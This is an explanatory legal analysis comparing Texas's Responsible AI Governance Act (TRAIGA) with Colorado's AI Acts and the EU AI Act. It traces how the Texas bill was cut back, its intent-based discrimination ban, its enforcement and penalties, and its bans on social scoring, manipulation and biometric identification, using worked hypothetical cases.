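# Giovanni Capriglione's Texas AI law (TRAIGA) compared with Colorado's AI Act and the EU AI Act

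## The three laws and how each was changed

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans a short list of uses of artificial intelligence, most of them only when the person who builds or runs the system intends harm. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, also sets up an advisory council and a "sandbox", a programme that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual state licences. TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026.

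Giovanni Capriglione, the author of TRAIGA, is a Republican from Southlake who has served in the Texas House since 2013 (Ballotpedia, *Giovanni Capriglione*). He chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus when he drafted the law. *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione Cancels Re-election Bid*, from the trade outlet Industry Insider, ranks him as the most prominent Texas legislator on technology in recent sessions, with five technology bills signed into law in 2025. In July 2025, a month after the governor signed TRAIGA, Capriglione announced that he would not run again (The Texas Tribune, 2025). His term ends on 12 January 2027.

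Lawyers compare TRAIGA with Colorado's AI Act and the EU AI Act because its first version resembled both. A law-firm briefing, Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), describes that version as taking a similar comprehensive, risk-based approach. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, had followed the EU's grading of risks but defined risk more narrowly, according to another firm's briefing, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Capriglione gave the same title to two bills. The risk-based one, HB 1709 of December 2024, never passed, and HB 149 of March 2025 became the law.

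### Roles, decisions and levels of risk

Suppose a software firm sells a program that scores rental applicants, and a landlord uses the scores. The firm is the developer (the "provider" in EU law) and the landlord is the deployer. Granting or refusing the lease is a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to something important. Capriglione's Texas bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, listed the fields that counted: housing, jobs, education, financial services, insurance, health care, utilities, legal services, transport, essential government services, voting, and criminal justice from sentencing to parole.

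That bill defined a high-risk system as one that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision. A system met that test only if the decision-maker considered its output, the output was likely to alter the outcome, and the output weighed more heavily than any other factor. If the landlord gave more weight to income than to the score, the scoring program was not high-risk.

The bill's list of decisions included employment, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", so it is unclear whether a job applicant could have used the rights it gave consumers.

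The EU act covers a wider range of AI uses, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts into four levels of risk. The act bans uses in the top level, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personal traits. The second level, high-risk systems, includes software that sorts CVs, scores loan applicants or marks exams, as well as safety components in products, such as those for robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to assess its risks, check the quality of its data, document it, log its activity and provide for human oversight. The third level, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, has disclosure duties. The fourth has no such duties and includes spam filters, video games and the vast majority of AI now used in the EU.

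HB 1709 and SB 24-205 adopted the EU's high-risk level but tied it to decisions about people, and had no counterpart to the EU's rules for products. Both relied on impact assessments, in which the deployer describes in writing a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

### What HB 1709 would have required

The bill grew out of a multistate working group of lawmakers led by Senator Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat. Capriglione worked closely with the group, and HB 1709 followed Maroney's own bill in many ways, according to *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In late 2024 Capriglione emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties and asked for comments by 18 November. The draft called for an impact assessment twice a year and for a qualified person to oversee each high-risk system, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator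 Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*.

When Capriglione filed the bill on 23 December, some of these requirements had been loosened. The assessment was now yearly, and the list of deployer duties no longer included the human overseer. But the fines had risen steeply since the draft, according to *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) in Fortune.

Under the filed bill, the central duty of developers, deployers and distributors (firms that sell a system they did not build) was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful discrimination by an AI system in use. Each party also had more specific duties based on its role.

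A developer had to give each deployer a written "High-Risk Report" before handing over the system. The report had to cover proper and improper uses, limitations that could lead to discrimination, the type of training data, the checks for bias, and the system's performance on measures such as accuracy and explainability. The developer had 30 days to update the report after a substantial change to the system. A developer who had reason to believe a system broke the rules had to fix it immediately, and withdraw or recall it if necessary. Developers of generative AI also had to keep detailed records of their training data. Meyer noted that this appeared to go further than the EU Act, which requires only summaries.

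A deployer had to complete the impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification", which Capriglione had limited to deliberate changes that reasonably increase the risk of algorithmic discrimination. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, objected that frontier language models change almost monthly, so companies would be rewriting these documents constantly. But many routine updates would arguably have fallen outside the definition, though a cautious legal department might have reassessed anyway.

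Developers and deployers also needed a risk management policy that was reasonable for their size and the sensitivity of the data, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as one benchmark. Consumers had to be told, before or during their dealings with a high-risk system, that it was AI, what it was for, which factors it would use in a decision and what part humans played. Someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights were harmed by a decision could appeal it and ask the deployer for a clear explanation. The bill set no procedure for appeals and named nobody to hear them. Firms that met the federal definition of a small business were exempt from the whole chapter.

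### From HB 1709 to HB 149

Capriglione filed a revised bill on 14 March 2025, the last day for new bills. It omitted the term "high-risk" and nearly all the duties attached to it.

| | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as filed, March 2025 | TRAIGA as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Developers, distributors, deployers | None | None |
| Developer's report to deployers | Required | None | None |
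| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None | None |
| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | None | None |
| Notice to consumers that they are dealing with AI | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Consumer appeal and explanation | Consequential decisions by high-risk systems | Harmful decisions by any AI system | None |
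| Small-business exemption | Yes | No | No |

The refiled bill, *H.B. No. 149*, was broader than the original in some ways. Because it dropped the high-risk category, "developer" and "deployer" covered anyone who built or used any AI system in Texas business, including small firms. Capriglione also extended consumers' right of appeal to harmful decisions by any AI system, and added a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" aimed at online services that use AI to suppress users' political speech. The enacted law contained neither the appeal right nor the viewpoint ban.

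TRAIGA retains one trace of the older design, a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although no section of the chapter now requires reasonable care.

A House committee heard testimony on TRAIGA on 26 March 2025 and approved a substitute text on 2 April, according to the Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2025). The full House passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April. The Senate amended it and passed it 31 to 0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17 on 30 May. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June.

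### Why Capriglione cut the bill

Critics began attacking HB 1709 within days of its filing. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that anti-discrimination law already covers AI and that the bill would add "a third layer of regulation". Ball called the bill "a great example of the 'Brussels Effect'", the tendency of other governments to adopt European standards through institutional momentum. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs a legal-AI company, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) that Capriglione had modelled the bill on the EU Act and gone further than Colorado. He also wrongly called its key definitions circular. "Substantial factor" depended on "consequential decision", but "consequential decision" had its own list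 of fields.

The charge that HB 1709 copied Europe is partly true. The bill listed its banned uses under the heading "unacceptable risk", the EU's name for its top risk level, and referred to systems "placed in the market or put into service", a standard phrase in EU product law. But most of its provisions came through Maroney's group and its American bills. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted a tougher bill and told Meyer that this one was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the EU Act. The earlier draft had covered any AI output that was a "contributing factor" in a decision. Scherer feared that changing this to "substantial factor" would let companies avoid the law by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

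Federal policy also changed in January 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order on American AI dominance and the removal of burdensome rules. Davis Polk places the cutting back of the Texas bill directly after that order, but the order can't be the whole explanation. Capriglione was still defending HB 1709 in February, when he told Pluribus News (*Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*) that there were "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability" over AI's effects on the economy and society. The same report says free-market groups derided the bill as a "blue-state model", and suggests that the new administration's attitude gave their criticism more weight.

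When the new text appeared, Capriglione did not answer the outlet's request for comment, but Spencer Ward, the executive director of his caucus, wrote that the bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the past few months. This is the best direct evidence of motive from the time of the rewrite, and it suggests that the lobbying influenced the changes. In *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), the TCAI, which campaigns for AI transparency, also mentions "aggressive pushback" from the technology industry and free-market groups before the refiling.

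After the signing, Capriglione gave his reasons in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, while Texas aims to prevent and respond to harm from its misuse. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he said, and he listed "listening to industry" among the drafters' aims. He wanted baseline guardrails early because he thought states had been too slow to pass consumer privacy laws. Much of the law as it applies to private companies, he said, was meant to stop them from knowingly deploying systems that harm consumers. These reasons support the finished law but do not explain why a bill he had defended in February was unacceptable by the middle of March.

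Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, also suggested to the IAPP that Texas lawmakers may have hoped to placate members of Congress who wanted to block state AI laws altogether. Capriglione said he had filed the bill and done most of the work on it before Congress raised that idea, so Brown's theory could explain, at most, the later amendments.

The rewrite won over some of the first bill's opponents. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute praised it as a "sensible course correction" away from European-style regulation, though he worried about the viewpoint ban. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, celebrated the new bill's passage through the House and credited Capriglione and "hundreds of stakeholders". MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) was less favorable, calling the result "a retreat from robust regulation"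 and a victory for industry groups wary of compliance costs.

### The Colorado and EU laws since 2024

The high-risk duties in the two laws that HB 1709 resembled have not yet taken effect, and Colorado's never will in their original form. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but told lawmakers in a letter that he had reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). Its duties were to start on 1 February 2026, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, passed in a special session in August 2025, delayed them to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act and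 replaced it. The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk management programme and the explicit duty of care. It replaces them with notice to consumers, correction of wrong personal data and human review of adverse outcomes, according to Vivek's summary for the legislature's staff, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

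The EU Act has kept its structure, but its high-risk duties have been delayed. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote for it on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* records the member states' final approval on 29 June. It has been in force since 27 July. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the start for high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual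 sexual images or child sexual abuse material, which the Commission says will apply from December 2026.

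## From risk duties and impact assessments to a test of intent

TRAIGA's rule on discrimination went through four versions in about eight months. In the October 2024 draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, Capriglione defined algorithmic discrimination almost exactly as Colorado had. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied the term to any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait such as sex, race or age. "Treatment" covers a tool that marks an applicant down for being a woman, while "impact" covers disparate impact, where women fare worse regardless of what the tool's makers intended. Capriglione left out two traits on Colorado's list, limited English proficiency and reproductive health.

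In HB 1709, Capriglione shortened the definition to "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification", dropping the word "impact". This probably changed less than it seems to, because federal employment law treats some unintended disparities as unlawful, and those would still have counted. HB 1709 also required reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, a duty a company could breach without intending to discriminate.

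The larger change came in March 2025, when HB 149 as filed replaced the duty of care with a ban on building or using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" and added that disparate impact alone does not show intent. Section 552.056 of the enacted law keeps both rules nearly verbatim. During the spring, lawmakers added a definition of "protected class" and special treatment for insurers and banks. Under the final wording, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent, so it can still support a case that has other evidence, such as an incriminating email.

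### Duties in Colorado and the EU

SB 24-205 imposed the same duty of reasonable care as HB 1709 but reached more systems. The AI output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, whereas the Texas bill required it to outweigh every other factor.

A Colorado deployer would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment every year and after major changes, and a yearly check that each system was not discriminating. A deployer that found discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A person who received an adverse decision would have learned the main reasons for it and the sources of the data, and could have corrected mistakes and appealed, to a human where technically feasible. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment, provided they did not train the system on their own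 data. Companies that met all their duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the requirement to look for bias but keeps most individual rights. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. The deployer must give notice beforehand, though a prominent public posting is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

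The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. This addresses the rubber-stamping that Matt Scherer feared in Texas. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. But the new act no longer expressly requires the explanation to give the "principal reason or reasons" for a decision. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules clarifying what the explanation must contain.

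The EU act puts more of the work on the provider, before the system reaches a customer. Besides the duties on risk, data and oversight, the provider must register the system, give deployers adequate information, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### One hiring tool under four laws

Suppose an employer buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. It picks 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 1,000 women (18%). Nobody intended the gap. Perhaps the tool learned from the employer's past hires, who were mostly men.

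In Texas, neither the employer nor the vendor has broken section 552.056. Neither has to measure the gap, and a private employer does not have to tell applicants that software ranked them. If the employer notices the gap and keeps using the software, it is less clear whether it has broken the section. Knowing about a result is different from wanting it, but TRAIGA does not define intent.

SB 24-205 would have required the employer to check for this kind of gap every year. Finding one would not have proved a violation, because the disparity also had to be unlawful. An employer that had done the required work could also have relied on the presumption of reasonable care, while one that had never checked would have been in a much weaker position.

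Under SB 26-189, all 1,520 rejected applicants will be able to get an explanation and ask for human review. But nobody will have to compare the women's rate with the men's, and a letter explaining one woman's rejection will not show the pattern across the other 819. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. The new act confirms that vendor and employer can both be liable, each for its share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

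From December 2027, the EU act will require the vendor to manage the tool's risks and data quality before selling it. A gap of this size would be a reason to ask whether the vendor had done so. Whether the gap is itself unlawful depends mainly on the EU's separate equality law, which also covers indirect discrimination.

Now suppose investigators find an email in which the employer asks the vendor to screen out women, and the vendor agrees. In Texas, both companies have now broken the ban, and the gap in the shortlist, which was not enough evidence on its own, supports the case. Under SB 24-205, the email would have shown unlawful treatment as well as impact. Under SB 26-189, the notice and review duties stay the same, but the applicants' discrimination claims become far easier to prove. The EU's high-risk duties also stay the same, because they apply regardless of intent.

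All this assumes that TRAIGA's ban covers hiring, which legal commentators disagree about. McGinnis and Carter (2025), in *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation*, write that the act does not apply to employment and that businesses owe no nondiscrimination duties under it to people acting as employees or applicants. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026) describes the act as preventing intentional discrimination in employment.

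Bloomberg Law's reading fits the text better. Section 552.056 protects any "protected class", meaning a group that state or federal civil rights law protects from discrimination, and those laws cover hiring. The first reading presumably relies on the definition of "consumer", which excludes anyone acting in an employment context (Capriglione's October draft had no such exclusion), but section 552.056 does not use that word.

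The definition of "consumer" could still hurt job applicants in another way. TRAIGA requires the attorney general to run a website where "a consumer" can complain, and a complaint there gives the attorney general the power to issue an investigative demand. A woman whom the tool rejected may be protected by the ban but have no clear right to file the complaint. Colorado's SB 26-189 avoids this problem by expressly counting employees and job applicants as consumers.

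### What replaced the impact assessment

TRAIGA keeps much of HB 1709's impact assessment as a list of information that the attorney general can demand after a complaint. Under section 552.103(b), the list includes the system's purpose, context and benefits, its inputs and outputs, its performance metrics, its known limitations, and the monitoring and safeguards after launch. HB 1709's yearly assessment covered all of these, often in the same words. The list also includes the type of training data, which HB 1709 had placed in the developer's report to deployers. The wording on monitoring, including the phrase "oversight, use, and learning process", is now in force in Texas and also appears in SB 24-205, Colorado's repealed act.

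HB 1709 required deployers to analyse whether a system posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and to record what they had done about it. This was the most important part of the assessment, and it is missing from the list of what the attorney general can request. The attorney general can still ask for "any other relevant documentation" that is reasonably necessary, but an employer that never tested its hiring tool for bias would have no analysis to hand over.

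Under HB 1709, deployers would have had the assessment on file before anyone complained and would have had to keep it for at least three years after they last used the system. But under TRAIGA, a company can write most of its "high-level" descriptions after it receives the demand. McGinnis and Carter nevertheless advise companies to keep documentation.

### From complaint to penalty

Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect TRAIGA to expose many companies to investigation but few to punishment. The enforcement procedure supports that prediction.

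Under section 552.103, an investigation begins with a complaint submitted through the attorney general's website. A single complaint, which the sender need not swear to or verify, is enough for the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand. HB 1709 set a higher standard by requiring reasonable cause to believe that a company was breaking the law, but that bill let the attorney general act without a complaint.

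Ferraro and Saber argue that if a Texan complained that a language model censors speech, the attorney general could demand documents from both the Texas company that offers the model and the out-of-state firm that built it. But the list of information that can be demanded applies to "the person reported", so the complaint might have to name both companies.

If the attorney general concludes that a company has broken the law, the office must send a written notice identifying the provisions at issue. The company then has 60 days, twice as long as under HB 1709, to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies where necessary. If it does so, the attorney general cannot sue. McGinnis and Carter note that this opportunity appears to cover even violations involving discrimination and child sexual abuse material.

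SB 24-205 had no such waiting period, although a company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation while following a recognised risk framework. SB 26-189 gives companies 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but knowing or repeated violators have no right to that time, and the provision expires in 2030. Texas gives the 60 days even to deliberate violators, who will be the typical ones because most of TRAIGA's bans on private companies require intent.

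A company that fails to cure still has defences. It is not liable if someone else used its system in a banned way, which would protect the hiring tool's vendor if the employer alone had set out to exclude women. It is also not liable if it "discovers a violation" through outside feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or, in some cases, internal review. The March version of the bill required a company to discover and cure the violation. The final text omits "and cures", so on a literal reading a company could find its own violation, leave it in place and win in court. A judge might well reject that reading. The defence also fits poorly with an intent standard, because a company usually knows what it intended without testing. It makes more sense where one employee acted without the company's knowledge.

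Summaries of the act tend to be imprecise about the legal effect of following a framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). McGinnis and Carter link it to the presumption of reasonable care, while Ferraro and Saber treat it as a defence in itself. In the enacted text, following a framework matters only when a company discovers a violation through internal review, not when it learns of one from a user's feedback or from testing.

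HB 1709 reserved the presumption of reasonable care for companies that had met their duties, and the March bill reserved it for those that had met their duties to prevent banned uses. The final text gives it to everyone, without conditions. Because the act no longer imposes a duty of reasonable care, the presumption probably has little effect.

If the case reaches a penalty, the amount depends heavily on whether the court considers the violation curable.

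| Fine | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned use, curable but not cured | $40,000–100,000 | $80,000–200,000 | $10,000–12,000 |
| Other violation, curable but not cured | $5,000–10,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $10,000–12,000 |
| Uncurable violation | $40,000–100,000 | $80,000–200,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| Continuing violation, per day | $1,000–20,000 | $2,000–40,000 | $2,000–40,000 |

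TRAIGA does not define "curable", though an uncurable violation carries at least six times the penalty of a curable one. It is unclear, for instance, whether an employer that switches off a discriminatory hiring tool has cured the violation for the women it already rejected.

Both Colorado acts treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, so the state's general consumer protection law sets the penalties. As in Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the acts. Capriglione's October draft would have let consumers sue to stop a banned use, but he removed that provision before filing HB 1709.

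### The insurer with 5,000 wrongful denials

Capriglione told the IAPP that if an insurer's AI tool wrongly denied policies to 5,000 homeowners, the insurer could be liable for each denial. At TRAIGA's rates, the penalties would total $50–60 million if the violations were curable and the insurer failed to cure them, or $400 million to $1 billion if they were uncurable. The IAPP's article gives only the higher range, as if it applied to every uncured violation.

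A more basic problem with the example is that TRAIGA does not ban wrongful denials. A tool that rejects 5,000 good customers because of a software error does not violate the act. The closest ban, on intentional discrimination, mostly exempts insurers. Section 552.056 does not apply to insurance services if the insurer is subject to the state's existing rules on unfair insurance practices, and the exemption also covers developers that supply insurers. To violate the act, such an insurer would have to break one of the other bans, such as the ban on systems whose sole intent is to violate constitutional rights.

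The count of 5,000 is also open to question. The act sets fines "for each violation", but section 552.056 forbids developing or deploying a system with a certain intent. A court could treat each denial as a violation, as Capriglione does, or decide that the company deployed one system and so committed one violation. In that case, the fine for a curable violation would be at most $12,000, plus daily penalties if the violation continued.

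Colorado also gives insurers special treatment, but on different grounds. Both of its acts treat insurers as compliant if they are subject to a state law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms and predictive models. SB 26-189 still covers insurers when they hire staff.

### The argument over intent

The main objection to an intent standard is that much algorithmic bias is unintentional. McGinnis and Carter describe how bias can enter a model through its developers' assumptions or its training data and then reproduce existing inequalities on a large scale. The hiring tool, for example, shortlists women at three-fifths of the men's rate, but section 552.056 does not apply because nobody intended that result.

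Intent is also hard to prove. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to record each system's intended purpose as protection against accusations. The advice is sensible, but the maker of a badly biased tool could honestly write such a record.

Supporters can answer that companies need to know in advance what is illegal. Under TRAIGA, an employer can be fairly confident that an accidental disparity won't bring a fine, and it avoids the cost of yearly assessments. Existing civil rights law still applies, so a woman the tool rejected has the same discrimination claims as before. Section 552.056 applies only to discrimination that other laws already forbid, but it adds a state enforcer that can seek fines and a rule that covers the companies that build the tools as well as those that use them.

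This answer addresses cost better than it addresses the detection of discrimination. A discrimination claim depends on someone noticing the pattern, and a rejected applicant normally sees only her own result. HB 1709 would have made large employers look for foreseeable discrimination every year, although its "substantial factor" test and its definition of "consumer" might have excluded some hiring tools. Federal agencies have also become less likely to pursue these claims since President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability on 23 April 2025, the day the Texas House passed TRAIGA. This leaves more of the claims to the applicants themselves.

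## The Texas bans and the EU's prohibited practices

TRAIGA contains five bans besides the one on intentional discrimination. Four deal with subjects that Article 5 of the EU act also covers: manipulation, social scoring, biometric identification and sexual content. The fifth, on systems meant to impair constitutional rights, has no European counterpart.

Much of the Texas list began as a copy of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Five of the six bans in HB 1709 corresponded to points in that article, in places almost word for word. The sixth covered sexual content, which Texas lawmakers took up before the EU did.

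| Practice the EU bans | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation that causes significant harm | Nearly the same ban | Deceptive trade practices; inciting self-harm, violence or crime | Inciting self-harm, violence or crime |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | Similar ban, covering more traits | None | None |
| Social scoring | Ban for everyone | Ban for government | Ban for government |
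| Predicting crime from profiling alone | None | None | None |
| Face scraping; live biometric identification by police | Ban on identifying people with biometrics and gathered images | Similar ban for government, if it harms rights | Ban for government, if it violates rights; consent law for companies |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | None | None | None |
| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Similar ban | None | None |
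| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Systems "capable of producing" it | Systems with that "sole intent" | Systems with that "sole intent"; sexual chatbots that imitate children |

The Commission issued guidelines on Article 5 on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans took effect. They offer legal explanations and practical examples but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

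### Social scoring

HB 1709 had the widest social scoring ban of these texts, wider in one respect than the EU's. It barred anyone from building or using a system that evaluated people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics "with the intent to determine a social score". The ban applied even if the system caused no harm, and the bill did not explain what made a score "social". Read literally, it might have covered passenger ratings in a taxi app.

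Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, bans social scoring only when it leads to bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The ban applies to companies and public bodies, and to sellers and users, regardless of intent. It covers only evaluations that take place "over a certain period of time".

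When Capriglione refiled his bill in March 2025, he brought its wording closer to the EU's but narrowed its scope. The Texas Legislature's filed text of HB 149 repeated both of the EU's kinds of bad treatment almost verbatim, even though the rewrite followed complaints about copying Europe. But the new ban applied only to government and expressly exempted commercial systems. It also added a third harm, "infringement, constraining, or otherwise chilling" of a legal right, and required a score to lead to "all" three harms before the ban applied, whereas the EU text requires "either or both" of its two. A city could have scored its residents unfairly, using irrelevant data, as long as it didn't interfere with their legal rights.

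Lawmakers changed this before the bill passed. Under section 552.053 of the Texas Legislature's enacted text, the ban applies if a score "may result in" any one of the three harms, so the state does not have to wait until someone loses a home or a benefit. Lawmakers also removed the phrase about a period of time.

The section requires only the intent "to calculate or assign a social score" or something similar, not a wish to hurt anyone. An agency that buys scoring software and runs it on residents will normally intend to score them, so the intent standard protects agencies here much less than it protects companies accused of discrimination.

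The bigger limit is that the section binds only state and local government, and the definition of "governmental entity" leaves out hospital districts and public universities. The section also covers only using or deploying a system, so a company that builds a social scoring system for a city does not violate it.

### A tenant score used by a city and a landlord

Suppose a company sells a tenant score based on two years of applicants' social media posts and unpaid parking fines. A city uses it to rank applicants for subsidised flats, and a private landlord uses it to choose tenants. Both reject the same woman, mainly because of her angry posts about a restaurant.

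In Texas, the city has probably violated section 552.053. It set out to score people by their behaviour, and the score led to bad treatment in a setting that has nothing to do with restaurants. The landlord rejected the same person for the same reason, but neither he nor the company that sold the score has violated the section. The woman could turn to housing law or TRAIGA's ban on intentional discrimination, but neither is likely to protect people who write angry restaurant reviews.

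In the EU, the city and the landlord would probably both violate Article 5. The seller could too, because the ban also covers putting such a system on the market.

HB 1709 would arguably have stopped both users as well, unless the landlord qualified as a small business. The March 2025 version would have allowed the landlord to use the score, and the case against the city would have depended on whether it had infringed one of the woman's rights. She might have argued that scoring people's posts discourages free speech. If the city had rejected her over parking fines instead, she would have found it much harder to name a right it had infringed.

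Now suppose the score uses only unpaid rent and damage to previous flats. This information is relevant to renting, and turning away someone who owes a year's rent is probably proportionate. A recital, an explanatory note at the front of the EU act, also says that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The landlord would probably not break the EU ban, and the city would probably not break either the EU or the Texas ban.

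For public bodies, TRAIGA's social scoring ban is somewhat broader than the EU's, because its third harm covers the infringement of any right under state or federal law. If the score led the city to reject disabled applicants unlawfully, the Texas ban could apply even though all the data was relevant.

A reasonable argument for limiting the social scoring ban to government is that people can't avoid dealing with the state, whereas a tenant rejected by one landlord can try another. The argument is weaker if most landlords in a town buy the same score.

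### Manipulation

HB 1709 copied the EU's manipulation ban nearly word for word. Both texts cover systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must lead people to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Distorting people's behaviour can be either "the objective" or "the effect" of the system, so a developer can't avoid the ban by showing that it wanted a different result. However, manipulative or deceptive techniques must still be purposeful, so their effect alone is not enough.

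The March 2025 bill replaced this with two narrower bans. The first was worded as a rule for the software itself, stating that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices". It was left out of the final law, though the state's existing law on deceptive trade practices still applies. The second became section 552.052, which prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person, or crime.

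A company might design a companion chatbot to tell lonely users that it will be deleted unless they keep paying, and one user might spend his savings as a result. HB 1709 and Article 5 were written to prohibit this kind of deception, provided that losing the savings counts as significant harm. Section 552.052 does not cover it, because spending money is neither self-harm nor a crime.

In other cases, the Texas ban is wider than the EU's because it doesn't require deception or harm. A chatbot designed to talk teenagers into shoplifting would violate it even if none of them stole anything. The developer might reply that TRAIGA also forbids interpreting the chapter containing the ban in a way that harms free speech, but courts have not yet defined that provision.

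But a chatbot can also encourage a teenager to self-harm without anyone intending it, and section 552.052 does not apply to that. The EU has a better chance of reaching such a system through its separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. That ban also covers effects and does not require purposeful manipulation. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, says Article 5 forbids, for example, voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children.

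HB 1709 had its own version of the EU's vulnerability ban. It added race, colour, religion, sex and national origin to the EU's list and required only "harm", where the EU requires "significant harm". Capriglione had removed the ban by March.

### Biometric identification and scraping

Article 5 forbids anyone to build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. It also restricts live biometric identification by police in public places, such as matching faces on street cameras against a watchlist. Police may do this only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they start, except in an emergency, when they must request it within 24 hours.

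HB 1709 had no such list of exceptions. It banned using AI to identify a specific individual if the system had been developed with biometric identifiers and images gathered from public sources.

TRAIGA applies this ban only to government, and only if gathering the data or images would "infringe on any right of the individual" under the constitution or other law. An agency therefore violates the ban only if it is already violating someone's rights. The March bill was a little stricter because it also covered systems that would "chill" a right. The definition of "biometric data" also excludes data generated from a photograph or video, which is what facial recognition normally uses. The ban mentions gathering images separately, so it may still cover an agency that scrapes photographs, but the wording is open to dispute.

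One sentence, section 552.054(c), applies to private companies. It makes a violation of section 503.001, the Texas biometric consent law, a violation of TRAIGA too. The consent law covers companies that capture fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans or records of face geometry for a commercial purpose without telling people and getting their consent. A company can violate it without intending harm, so this is an important exception to TRAIGA's usual intent standard.

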